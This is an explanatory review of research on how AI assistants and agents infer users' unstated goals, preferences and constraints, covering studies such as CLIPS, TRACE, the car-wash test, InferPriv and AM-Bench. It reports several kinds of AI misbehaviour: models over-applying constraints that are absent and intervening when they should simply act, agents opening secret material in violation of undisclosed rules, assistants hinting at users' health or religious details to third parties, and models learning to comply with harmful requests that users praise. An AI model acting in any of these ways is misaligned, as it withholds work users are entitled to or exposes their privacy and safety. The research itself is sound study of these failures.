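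The researchers showed 20 such scenes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. At the start of a scene, people who had seen the instruction gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23, about chance, for the others. By the end, both groups gave it a probability above 0.9, so people mainly used the instruction to identify the goal sooner. A Bayesian model of the scenes correlated with people's judgements at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without.

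The model only watched. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, turned it into an assistant, called CLIPS, that also has to help. It works in five steps:

1. It lists every goal the person might have and gives each the same probability.
2. For each goal, it plans how the two of them could reach it together, allowing for some inefficiency.
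3. When she speaks, it picks out the important steps of each plan, such as fetching a key, and assumes that she mentions a few of them at random. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use her exact words for those steps.
4. It multiplies the probability of each goal by how likely her words and movements would be under that plan.
5. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that are still possible.

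In the fourth step, CLIPS ignores its own past actions. Otherwise it might treat having stood still as evidence that she wants something she doesn't need help with.

Because of the fifth step, CLIPS considers all the goals she might have, rather than acting only on its best guess. Suppose she asks it to unlock "the red door" and there are two. CLIPS assigns a 60% probability to her wanting the blue gem and 40% to the green one. If it opens the first door, she can reach the blue gem in 10 steps, but the green one takes 30. If it opens the second, she can reach either in 14. The first door would take her 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 steps on average, so CLIPS opens the second, even though the first is better for the more likely goal.

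Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 household ones. In one household problem, a person puts three plates on a table and asks the assistant, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out that she needs three of each.

| | Probability given to the true goal, mazes | Households |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
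| People | 0.67 | – |

In the mazes, CLIPS's choices of how to help correlated at 0.96 with the average choices of 100 people, compared with 0.87 for the typical participant's choices. GPT-4V, an early language model that could process images, did worst, but it worked from a single picture with no examples, and its result doesn't show what current models can do.

The tests favoured CLIPS in one respect, because the simulated person it helped followed the kind of joint plan it assumes. They hardly tested how well it works when that assumption is wrong. CLIPS also needs a list of all the possible goals in advance, and it can't ask a question when the goal is unclear. It infers what someone wants done now and keeps nothing for next time, so its problem is closer to interpreting "It's cold in here" than "the JetBlue flight".

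### Letting users correct the inference

Later work has returned to lasting preferences, and one recent system lets the user check what it has inferred. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from the problem that any two real options differ in many ways. A student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably did so for the small classes, not because Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. Nothing in a standard statistical model of her choice favours class size over alphabetical order as the explanation.

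Their system asks a language model why someone might choose each option in many pairs, and condenses the reasons into about ten dimensions, such as how emotional a film is. It then learns preferences only along those dimensions. After each choice, it can also show the user in plain words what it would infer, and she can confirm, remove or change each statement. In two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films, using these dimensions improved predictions of new choices, and participants' edits improved the predictions further.

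An agent could do the same after booking the JetBlue flight. If he tells the traveller that she seems to like JetBlue, she can reply that she only wanted to leave early, which her wording left unclear. But she has to consider each statement, and the system will miss any preference outside the chosen dimensions.

### Feedback in chat logs

Chatbot users often reveal that an answer fell short without being asked to rate it. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" implies that the first plot wasn't good enough. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a way to collect such feedback automatically by prompting a language model to find and classify it. Users may praise the answer, rephrase the request, point out an error with or without correcting it, or ask for something that was missing. The method extracted over 170,000 samples, and the paper reports that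 training on them was useful. Newer conversations tended to contain more feedback than older ones.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found the signal harder to use. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. In LMSYS, whose users mostly came to compare models, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback. In WildChat, whose users mostly brought their own tasks, 30 of 34 did. Most of the feedback was negative. These shares are probably higher than in chats generally, because an earlier study had found feedback in the LMSYS conversations, and every WildChat conversation in the sample went beyond one message.

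Programs had trouble finding the same feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of it in full conversations with an improved prompt, and 39% of what the model flagged was not feedback. A stronger model might well do better, but the task isn't trivial for people either. Two annotators who had read the same guidelines agreed substantially but not perfectly on which messages were feedback.

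Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is more useful than the bare fact that someone complained. They had a stronger model rewrite each criticised answer to address the complaint, and trained another model on the results. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions.

They also compared the rewritten answers with answers that the same strong model wrote from scratch without seeing the complaint. An automatic scorer preferred the rewritten LMSYS answer 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, but only 19% when it couldn't. Either the complaints did little to improve the answers, or the scorer didn't detect the improvement.

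Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue for the second explanation. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and deliberately introduced errors, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then had models revise the answers with and without simulated feedback about the error. They did the same for 1,000 real complaints from chat logs.

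| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Next they looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other revision did not. For the real complaints, a strong language model acting as judge preferred the fixed answer just 34% of the time when the larger model wrote both answers, and 54% when the smaller one did. A judge that can't see what was wrong with an answer may prefer whichever one reads better.

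The results for planted errors are convincing, because the researchers knew what the errors were and human checks agreed well with the automatic measure (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the real complaints, agreement was much weaker, with a kappa of only 0.24. The measure also scored revisions on whether they did what the user had said, which favours a model that had read what the user said. All of these tests concern revising one answer. They show that complaints contain usable information, but a model trained on one user's complaints could still give other users worse answers.

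### When "not from the 80s" means "from the 80s"

A program can also detect a complaint about what is missing and infer that the user wants it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) uses a film-recommendation task in which a simulated user may reply, "The recommendations are not from the 80s." The user wants films from the 80s. This follows from Grice's maxim of relation, because few people would mention that a film isn't from the 80s unless they had wanted one that was. "I did not want a comedy" also contains a negative and a feature, but it means that comedies are unwelcome, because it describes the user's wish rather than the films recommended.

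The literal learner in the shape-collecting game would probably get the first sentence wrong, since it would attach a negative sentiment to the 80s. In one version of their system, Li and colleagues used a language model to extract preferences and spelled out the convention in its prompt. But the simulated user's replies come from templates, so the task doesn't show how often real users phrase complaints this way.

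The TRACE method treats each interpretation of a complaint as a guess to test. It adds one candidate constraint to those it has already accepted, recommends films that satisfy them all, and reads the user's reply. TRACE drops the new constraint if a reply contradicts the set, and accepts it after several replies in a row without a contradiction. It then looks for the next constraint.

When each method could show the user at most 20 sets of recommendations, TRACE ended with an acceptable set in 73% of 100 runs, and the best prompted language model in 42%. With a limit of 60, the figures were 86% and 48%. All methods received the same interpretation of the feedback, but the prompted model, Qwen3-4B, was small and had to come up with titles itself. TRACE used hand-written rules and no language model in this test.

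The value of testing is clearer from a comparison with programs that used the same rules but accepted every extracted constraint without testing it. At its default settings, TRACE succeeded in 90% of runs, while the best of these programs succeeded in 23%. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the extracted constraints with wrong ones, TRACE still succeeded in 60%, compared with 8%.

With a limit of 20 rounds of user feedback, TRACE used 18.6 on average, far more than most people would sit through to choose a film. When it tested each constraint only once, it used 4.4 rounds on average and succeeded in 65% of runs.

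Specific complaints save much of this effort. Li and colleagues also had TRACE play a version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with three hidden colours and 60 candidate constraints. When feedback revealed only whether a guess was wrong, TRACE tested 51 candidates on average and succeeded 74% of the time. When it could also use feedback that named the correct colour, it tested 18 and succeeded 99% of the time. A user who says "something from the 80s" instead of "no, try again" therefore helps in much the same way as a mushroom guide who describes a feature.

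### Explicit speaker models and trained networks

These systems differ in how much their designers assumed about speakers and how much they left to training:

| System | What the designers assumed | What training supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Literal and pragmatic learners of Sumers and colleagues | What praise, instructions and descriptions are about | How to tell the three apart |
| Neural network of Sumers and colleagues | Almost nothing about wording | The whole step from messages to weights |
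| CLIPS | The speaker has a plan and mentions a few of its steps | How likely she is to use particular words |
| Flight-booking learner of Lin and colleagues | The speaker partly wants today's flight booked | How people describe their tastes |
| TRACE, in the main film test | A complaint points to an unmet requirement | Nothing |
| Training on chat logs | A remark is praise or a complaint about the last answer | Nearly everything else |

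Explicit assumptions let a system learn from very little speech, as the pragmatic learner did from ten rounds with one teacher. They also limit the system to features or goals someone has listed. A neural network can handle any wording, but it learns whatever patterns its data contain, including patterns in who chooses to speak.

### Who complains, and about what

Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot that gives long answers, and 200 of them would prefer short ones. If 30% of those 200 complain and 2% of the other 800 compliment the answers, the log contains 60 complaints and 16 compliments. A company that trained its chatbot only on these remarks, nearly four in five of which are negative, would shorten the answers and disappoint the 800 users who were content with long ones.

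A listener who knew how often each group speaks up could correct for this. Of the 924 people who said nothing, 140 (15%) want shorter answers, so silence only slightly lowers the initial estimate of 20%. But the log doesn't contain the rates of speaking up, 30% and 2%, and both depend on manners as well as satisfaction. A polite user may thank the chatbot and leave, or rephrase her question without mentioning that the answer was bad. Rephrasing is ambiguous because she may also do it after noticing that her first request was unclear.

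Praise in LMSYS is similarly poor evidence of a good answer. Liu and colleagues found that many of the praised answers there went to users who were trying to get a model to do something harmful and encouraged it when it complied. A chatbot trained to give more answers that users praise could learn to comply with such requests. Praise is good evidence in WildChat, where the requests that led to it were on average the clearest and most demanding ones.

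Many complaints also apply to only one person. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, a language model labeled only 47.9% of the feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with most of the labels. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The researchers reasonably exclude such remarks from training meant for all users.

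The vegan remark may be the most useful one in the log for a personal assistant, but it could still mislead. The user may be vegan, or she may be cooking for a vegan guest tonight. Someone correcting a single answer is usually thinking only about the current task. A listener who stores every correction as a lasting preference makes the same mistake as an agent who hears "the cheap jetblue flight" and concludes that the traveller is loyal to JetBlue.

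### What an assistant can give away

A system that learns what people want may also learn things they would rather keep private, and it can reveal those things when it acts for them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. The assistant never mentions the illness, but it asks the travel coordinator, a work contact, for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The coordinator can easily guess the illness from these requests. This is the same kind of inference an agent draws on hearing "the JetBlue flight", except that the assistant chose the words instead of the user.

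Huang and colleagues tested five models on 950 cases, each combining an invented user, one sensitive fact in the assistant's memory and a routine task such as booking a flight or a dinner. They measured leaks only in tasks that an assistant could complete without using the sensitive fact. Another language model then read the reply and made up to three guesses about the sender. In the results below, the assistants had been told not to overshare:

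| Model | Reply named the sensitive fact | Reader guessed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The right-hand column is adjusted for lucky guesses, using replies that the assistants wrote without the sensitive fact in memory. Each model wrote five replies per case, and a single revealing one counted as a leak, so the rate for any one message would be lower. A human recipient might also be less likely to try to work out the fact than a program asked to guess it. Even so, for most assistants, the instruction not to overshare prevented naming the fact far more reliably than hinting at it. Without that instruction, the program guessed correctly in 19% to 61% of cases.

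The hints were mostly attempts to be helpful. Assistants asked for less salt for users with high blood pressure, and for a return before sundown on Friday for Jewish users. Removing the name of the condition from the assistant's memory made little difference. One edited record still listed insulin and glucose monitors but no longer named diabetes. Across all ten sensitive facts, the reader's first guess from GPT-6.1-Sol's replies was right in 20.6% of cases with the names removed and 21.0% with the original records.

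Huang and colleagues suggest giving the assistant only the memories that a task requires, or having a second model remove revealing details before the message goes out. Neither method would suit a user who does need a fridge. The assistant could instead ask whether the room has a fridge, without mentioning medicine. If even that might reveal too much, Huang and colleagues propose that the assistant explain the risk to the user and let her decide whether to send the message.

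## Tests of AI agents on constraints the user did not state

An agent that deletes files or sends messages may do damage before the user can complain, so it has to infer her unstated constraints in advance instead of learning them from her complaints. Researchers test this by giving an agent a request that leaves something out, then checking whether it does what the user would have wanted. A low score can mean either that the agent failed to infer something it could have worked out from the request and its setting, or that the researchers withheld something nobody could have guessed.

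### Walk or drive?

In one test that spread online in early 2026, a user says she wants to wash her car and the car wash is 50 metres away, then asks whether she should walk or drive. She has to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. She doesn't state this constraint, but anyone who knows what a car wash is can infer it.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, run before April 2026, Wunderlich asked each model once whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and 42 of the 53 recommended walking. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models recommended driving every time, and 33 never recommended it. Most of the wrong answers gave the short distance and the fuel saved as reasons to walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the user might need the car there for an automatic wash, but still recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) prints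 similar answers from Gemini and DeepSeek.

Of 10,000 people who saw the same question and two buttons, 71.5% chose driving. Most of the models did worse over ten tries, and only seven did better. Some people probably clicked without thinking, but the question is also odd, since people seldom ask which of two things to do when only one is possible. A listener who assumes the speaker is cooperating may conclude that walking must be an option, perhaps because the car is already there.

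*The Model Says Walk* (March 2026) compares how strongly seven models favoured walking to a car wash and to a coffee shop at various distances, to test how they weigh distance against the need for the car. All seven became less inclined to recommend walking to the car wash as the distance grew, much as they did for the coffee shop. If they had treated the need for the car as a real limit, distance would have made no difference to their answers about the car wash. Instead, that need only lowered the score for walking by a roughly constant amount.

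Suppose a model scores walking to a coffee shop 100 metres away at 8, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds of walking over driving. If needing the car for an errand at the same distance subtracts 5, the resulting score of 3 still favours walking by about 20 to 1. The model recommends driving only at distances where the coffee-shop score is below 5. It treats the constraint like a weight in a reward function, which a short enough walk can outweigh.

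GPT-OSS-120B was the exception among the seven, preferring driving in all six phrasings of the question at 100 metres. In Wunderlich's test, the same model recommended driving only once in ten tries. *The Model Says Walk* compared the probabilities of the two answers, whereas Wunderlich had each model choose and give its reasons. A model's result on one question can evidently depend on how researchers ask it.

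The prompt can also change the result. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February, running each 20 times. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. Adding details about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised accuracy to 30%. A prompt that instead had the model set out the situation, task, action and result raised it to 85%. Stating the goal before answering apparently helped more than extra facts.

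That remedy worked much less well inside longer prompts. In March, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the same framework. When the framework was inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in products, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 out of 20 with the other. With the second prompt, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those recommended driving.

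### The same question without the constraint

A model that always recommended driving would get full marks on the car-wash question without inferring anything. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) therefore tested models on paired scenarios in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They wrote 100 everyday scenarios in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance, points to one answer but an unstated constraint rules it out. Each scenario has a partner that keeps the cue but removes the constraint, so the obvious answer becomes the right one. A partner for the car-wash question might say the car is already there. They also wrote two more versions of each scenario, one that states the constraint and one that adds an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

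They tested 14 models in May 2026. These are six of them:

| Model | Correct when the constraint applies | Correct when it is removed | Correct when the request states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 79.2% | 50.5% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 60.4% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 77.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.2 | 88.3% | 83.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 79.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% |

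Subtracting the second score from the first shows whether a model over-applies or under-applies constraints. Seven of the 14 models, including the first three in the table, over-applied them by more than 10 points. GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B under-applied them by more than 10 points, and the other five models were balanced. Without the paired items, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 would have looked equally good at inferring constraints, but the paired items showed that Claude was far more likely to apply a constraint that wasn't there.

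The irrelevant sentence lowered every model's accuracy by about 2 to 16 points. Like the failures in long prompts, this suggests that adding detail to a request can make a model less likely to notice what the user has left out.

Li and colleagues also tried four kinds of prompt on ten of the models, asking them to think step by step, list the task's preconditions, break down the goal, or check what would happen if things were different. On average, these prompts raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04 when the constraint applied, and increased the lean towards constraints by 0.42 to 0.48. Listing preconditions raised accuracy the most when the constraint applied, by 4.3 points, but lowered it by 38 points when the constraint didn't apply.

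At those rates, listing preconditions improves overall accuracy only if the constraint applies in more than about 90% of cases. When it applies less often, listing them may still be worthwhile if missing a constraint does much more harm than needless caution (about nine times as much if the constraint applies half the time). Jo's prompt might have the same drawback, but Jo didn't test it on a question where walking was the right answer.

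The prompts worked by getting models to mention the hidden constraint, but models that mentioned it tended to apply it whether or not it was relevant. This tendency was even stronger in four models that reasoned at length before answering. Claude Opus 4.6's difference rose from 28 points to 85, and all four were right at most 22% of the time when the researchers had removed the constraint. A drop this large may be partly due to scoring errors. A single language model, Qwen3-32B, judged every answer, and it may have tended to misread long answers that discuss a constraint before dismissing it.

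### Recognising a constraint and using it

A model can give the wrong answer because it doesn't recognise the constraint, or because it recognises it but doesn't use it. Li and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by examining the internal activity of two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell whether the model was processing a scenario with the constraint or the matching scenario without it. On scenarios it had not been trained on, the probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with how strongly the model favoured the right answer (0.13 and 0.22).

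This probe result is weaker evidence of knowledge than the paper's title suggests. The two versions of a scenario contain different words, so the probe may have detected the change in the situation rather than a conclusion about what the user has to do. A model could represent that the car is at home without inferring that the user needs to drive it.

The next experiment used activation patching to test what affects the answer. While a model processed a scenario with an unstated constraint, the researchers replaced its activity at one layer with activity from the version that stated the constraint. In Qwen3-14B, this typically multiplied the odds of the right answer by nearly 600. It had little effect when the constraint didn't apply, so the copied activity didn't just make the model more cautious in general. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same change had almost no effect.

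Qwen3-14B can therefore use information about the constraint in the form that a plain statement produces, but it often doesn't produce that form by itself. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret because the model was right 94% of the time when the request stated the constraint, so it must use such information somewhere. Li and colleagues changed only one layer and acknowledge that changing several might have worked. Neither model was among the seven that over-applied constraints, so these experiments don't explain that more common error.

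### Constraints an agent could look up

General knowledge is enough to answer the car-wash question, but many constraints depend on the user's circumstances, which an agent has to find out. *Implicit Intelligence*, published in February 2026, tests this with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's earbuds. The agent has to do more than connect the earbuds, because the sound is in stereo, so each person would hear only one channel, and the balance leans heavily to the right. Switching to mono also pauses the podcast. The agent can discover all of this by checking the phone's settings.

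Other scenarios carry more risk. A user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space expects it to keep current work and any files that have no backup. A user who asks an agent to forward an email thread to a new vendor expects it to remove internal comments about pricing first.

GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios, though on average it met 72.7% of the requirements in each. The weakest model met them all in 4.9%. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. In a sample of 156 partial failures, agents often acted without first exploring their environment, turned on a feature but missed the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

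The researchers revised draft scenarios to make models fail, then kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The best score therefore does not mean that assistants fail half of everyday requests. For example, an assistant that handles 95 of 100 ordinary requests correctly would score 50% if researchers kept only ten of them, including the five it got wrong.

The selection ensures that the scenarios are solvable, and two experts had to agree with each scenario's writer that users would expect its requirements. But every scenario contains a hidden requirement, so the pass rates can't show how often an agent would take needless precautions when there is none. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything. The researchers chose this because people often run automated assistants in the background and don't want interruptions, but it means an agent couldn't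 check with the user before deleting files, as a human assistant might.

### Rules that nobody disclosed

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, lets agents ask questions, though nobody answers them. It has 48 office and computing tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting permissions on a directory. Each task comes in a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either unclear or missing. The researchers paired five models with four harnesses, the programs that pass a model its information and carry out its actions. They ran each of the 20 pairings three times on every version, for 20,160 runs in all.

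| What the request lacks | Completed the task | Kept to all the rules | Did both | Asked for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Clear constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
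| Key constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

On average across the unclear and missing versions, gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 points, while gaps in the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. When key constraints were missing, every run that completed the task broke at least one of them, regardless of model or harness.

These figures are weak evidence of how well agents infer constraints, because the researchers deliberately removed the cues. In the scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open private profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these expose account details and credentials. The version with the missing constraint omits both the ban and the warnings. It also invites the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so a new employee given the same instructions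 would probably open the packet too.

Someone who wanted the packet left alone would be unlikely to add that invitation, so the invitation is evidence that no ban exists. An agent that opens the packet may be drawing a sensible conclusion from misleading words. The versions that omit the goal have a similar problem. In one task, the agent is supposed to count the lines in a file, but the request only identifies the file, so no listener could infer that the user wants a line count.

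The unclear versions are a somewhat fairer test. The scheduling example still bans clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions present the private profile and the packet as useful for the final submission. An agent could infer that a profile might hold private information. Across all the unclear versions, agents kept to the rules in 46.6% of runs. Because the descriptions are still misleading, this score reflects both poor inference and reasonable trust in what the agents had read.

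The missing-constraint results are still a useful warning to anyone who delegates work. The user may never learn that an agent broke a rule, because the finished work can look the same. In one task, a DeepSeek model produced identical reports in all 12 runs under two harnesses, though it had read secret material in some of those runs. A user who doesn't notice the violation can't correct it, so the agent can't learn from her correction.

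### Why agents seldom ask

Agents asked for information in 31.8% of runs where the goal was missing, but in only about 5% of runs where a constraint was missing. *AM-Bench* doesn't test why, but a likely reason is that a missing goal is easier to notice than a missing rule. An agent given only a file name can't tell what to do with the file, while an agent given a task, the tools for it and no sign of a ban has no apparent reason to ask.

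How often agents ask also depends on the harness. Averaged over the six kinds of gap, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and in 3.0% with OpenClaw. Developers may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining its model.

The researchers also estimated how often agents would succeed if every question they asked got a complete answer. Success with missing goals would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with missing constraints would rise only from zero to 3.2%. When constraints were missing, agents asked questions in only 5% of runs. Those runs would often have succeeded with complete answers, but the rest would not have changed. A user deciding whether to mention a rule shouldn't count on the agent to ask about it.

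An agent can still ask permission for an action without knowing that a rule forbids it. For example, it might check with the user before opening any private profile. This would keep it from breaking rules nobody had mentioned, but if it asked about every file, the user would soon find it easier to do the work herself.

Research agents, which search for documents and write long reports, seldom ask clarifying questions either. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what people leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used a research agent for two weeks and rewrote their question whenever an answer fell short. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question added something new. In 45% of these, the first question had lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population; in 37%, a precise technical term; and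 in 33%, a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison.

This is direct evidence of what people omit, though it comes from only three people and only from questions whose first answer had disappointed them. It also suggests that people sometimes omit details because they don't know the right term, a reason that models of efficient speakers don't cover. For example, someone may write "pain relievers" because she doesn't know the term "non-aspirin NSAIDs", rather than because she thinks the listener will find the rest obvious.

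In UNDERSPEC-DR, published in October 2026, Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests. On one test, removing every kind at once cut the scores of three agents by 60% to 65%. Missing scope and terms generally did more harm than missing preferences. Citation accuracy didn't change significantly in the two agents the researchers checked, so an agent could give a well-supported answer to a question the user hadn't meant to ask.

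The agent could infer some of the missing details but not others. When the words "moderate-to-severe" were removed from a question about methotrexate for atopic dermatitis, a skin disease, the agent still discussed severe cases and its score stayed perfect. Another question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, nothing in the question pointed to tonsils. The agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

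When all the details were removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the test, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. Most runs gave no sign that anything was missing. This isn't always a failure, because a general question about a drug for bleeding is reasonable as it stands. One of the agents, DR Tulu, also couldn't continue a conversation in its public version, so asking the user a question would have been of little use.

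In three of the four conditions, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption and carried on than when it gave no sign of noticing a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents notice mainly the larger gaps, which are harder to fill by guessing. A stated assumption still lets the user see what went wrong and correct it.

### When to ask, act or relax a requirement

More questions are not always better, since the answer may make no difference. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, set out when an agent needs one. The agent lists the options that would be best under each preference the user might have. It then does one of three things:

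- If one option is best whatever she prefers, it acts.
- If each possible preference has a best option but no option is best under all of them, it asks.
- If no option meets her requirements, it proposes the least costly change to them that she would permit.

Suppose a travel agent doesn't know whether a customer cares more about price or about arriving early. If one flight is both the cheapest and the earliest, he should book it without asking. If the cheapest flight arrives late, he needs to know which matters more to her. If she wants to arrive by nine for under $200 and no flight meets both conditions, learning more about her tastes won't help. He should offer her a $220 flight that arrives by nine, or whatever other compromise she would mind least.

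The rule is stricter than most people would want, because it ignores how likely each preference is and how annoying a question would be. An assistant in the flight-booking game could do better by booking before he was certain, but the rule requires him to ask as long as any doubt could change the booking. When the rule does require him to book, however, asking would waste the user's time, because no answer could lead to a better choice.

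The researchers tested models on 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching partners. The puzzles came in pairs, and the model should act on one and ask a question or propose a changed requirement on the other. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on puzzles where it should have acted, so it got about 14% of those wrong and less than 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors on puzzles where it should have acted.

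Clearer instructions about the answer reduced these errors. On half of the puzzles, Li and colleagues specified what a response had to contain and asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, from 85.7% to 94.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 92.1% to 97.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Writing out the best action under each preference makes it easy to see whether the same action is best in every case.

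These models intervened too often, whereas the agents in *AM-Bench* seldom asked. The tests used different models, but their tasks also differ. The puzzles give the model every constraint and identify what is uncertain, so it only has to decide whether the uncertainty matters. An agent working on someone's files first has to notice that something is missing. Good results on the puzzles therefore don't show that a model would ask about a rule nobody had mentioned. None of these tests has scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026.

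### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues similarly argue that a stated objective is evidence of what someone wants, not a definition of it.

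Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes between what a user asks for now, the goals behind her request, and the unstated standards she would expect a response to meet. A programmer who wants a bug fixed, for example, probably doesn't want the program rewritten in another language. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally, which can miss a constraint, nor too liberally, which can add one the user doesn't have.

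Under the constitution, Claude should also ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Asking would help a travel agent who doesn't know whether price or arrival time matters more. It probably would not have helped in the *AM-Bench* scheduling task, where the request that omitted the ban gave the agent no reason to think anything was unclear.
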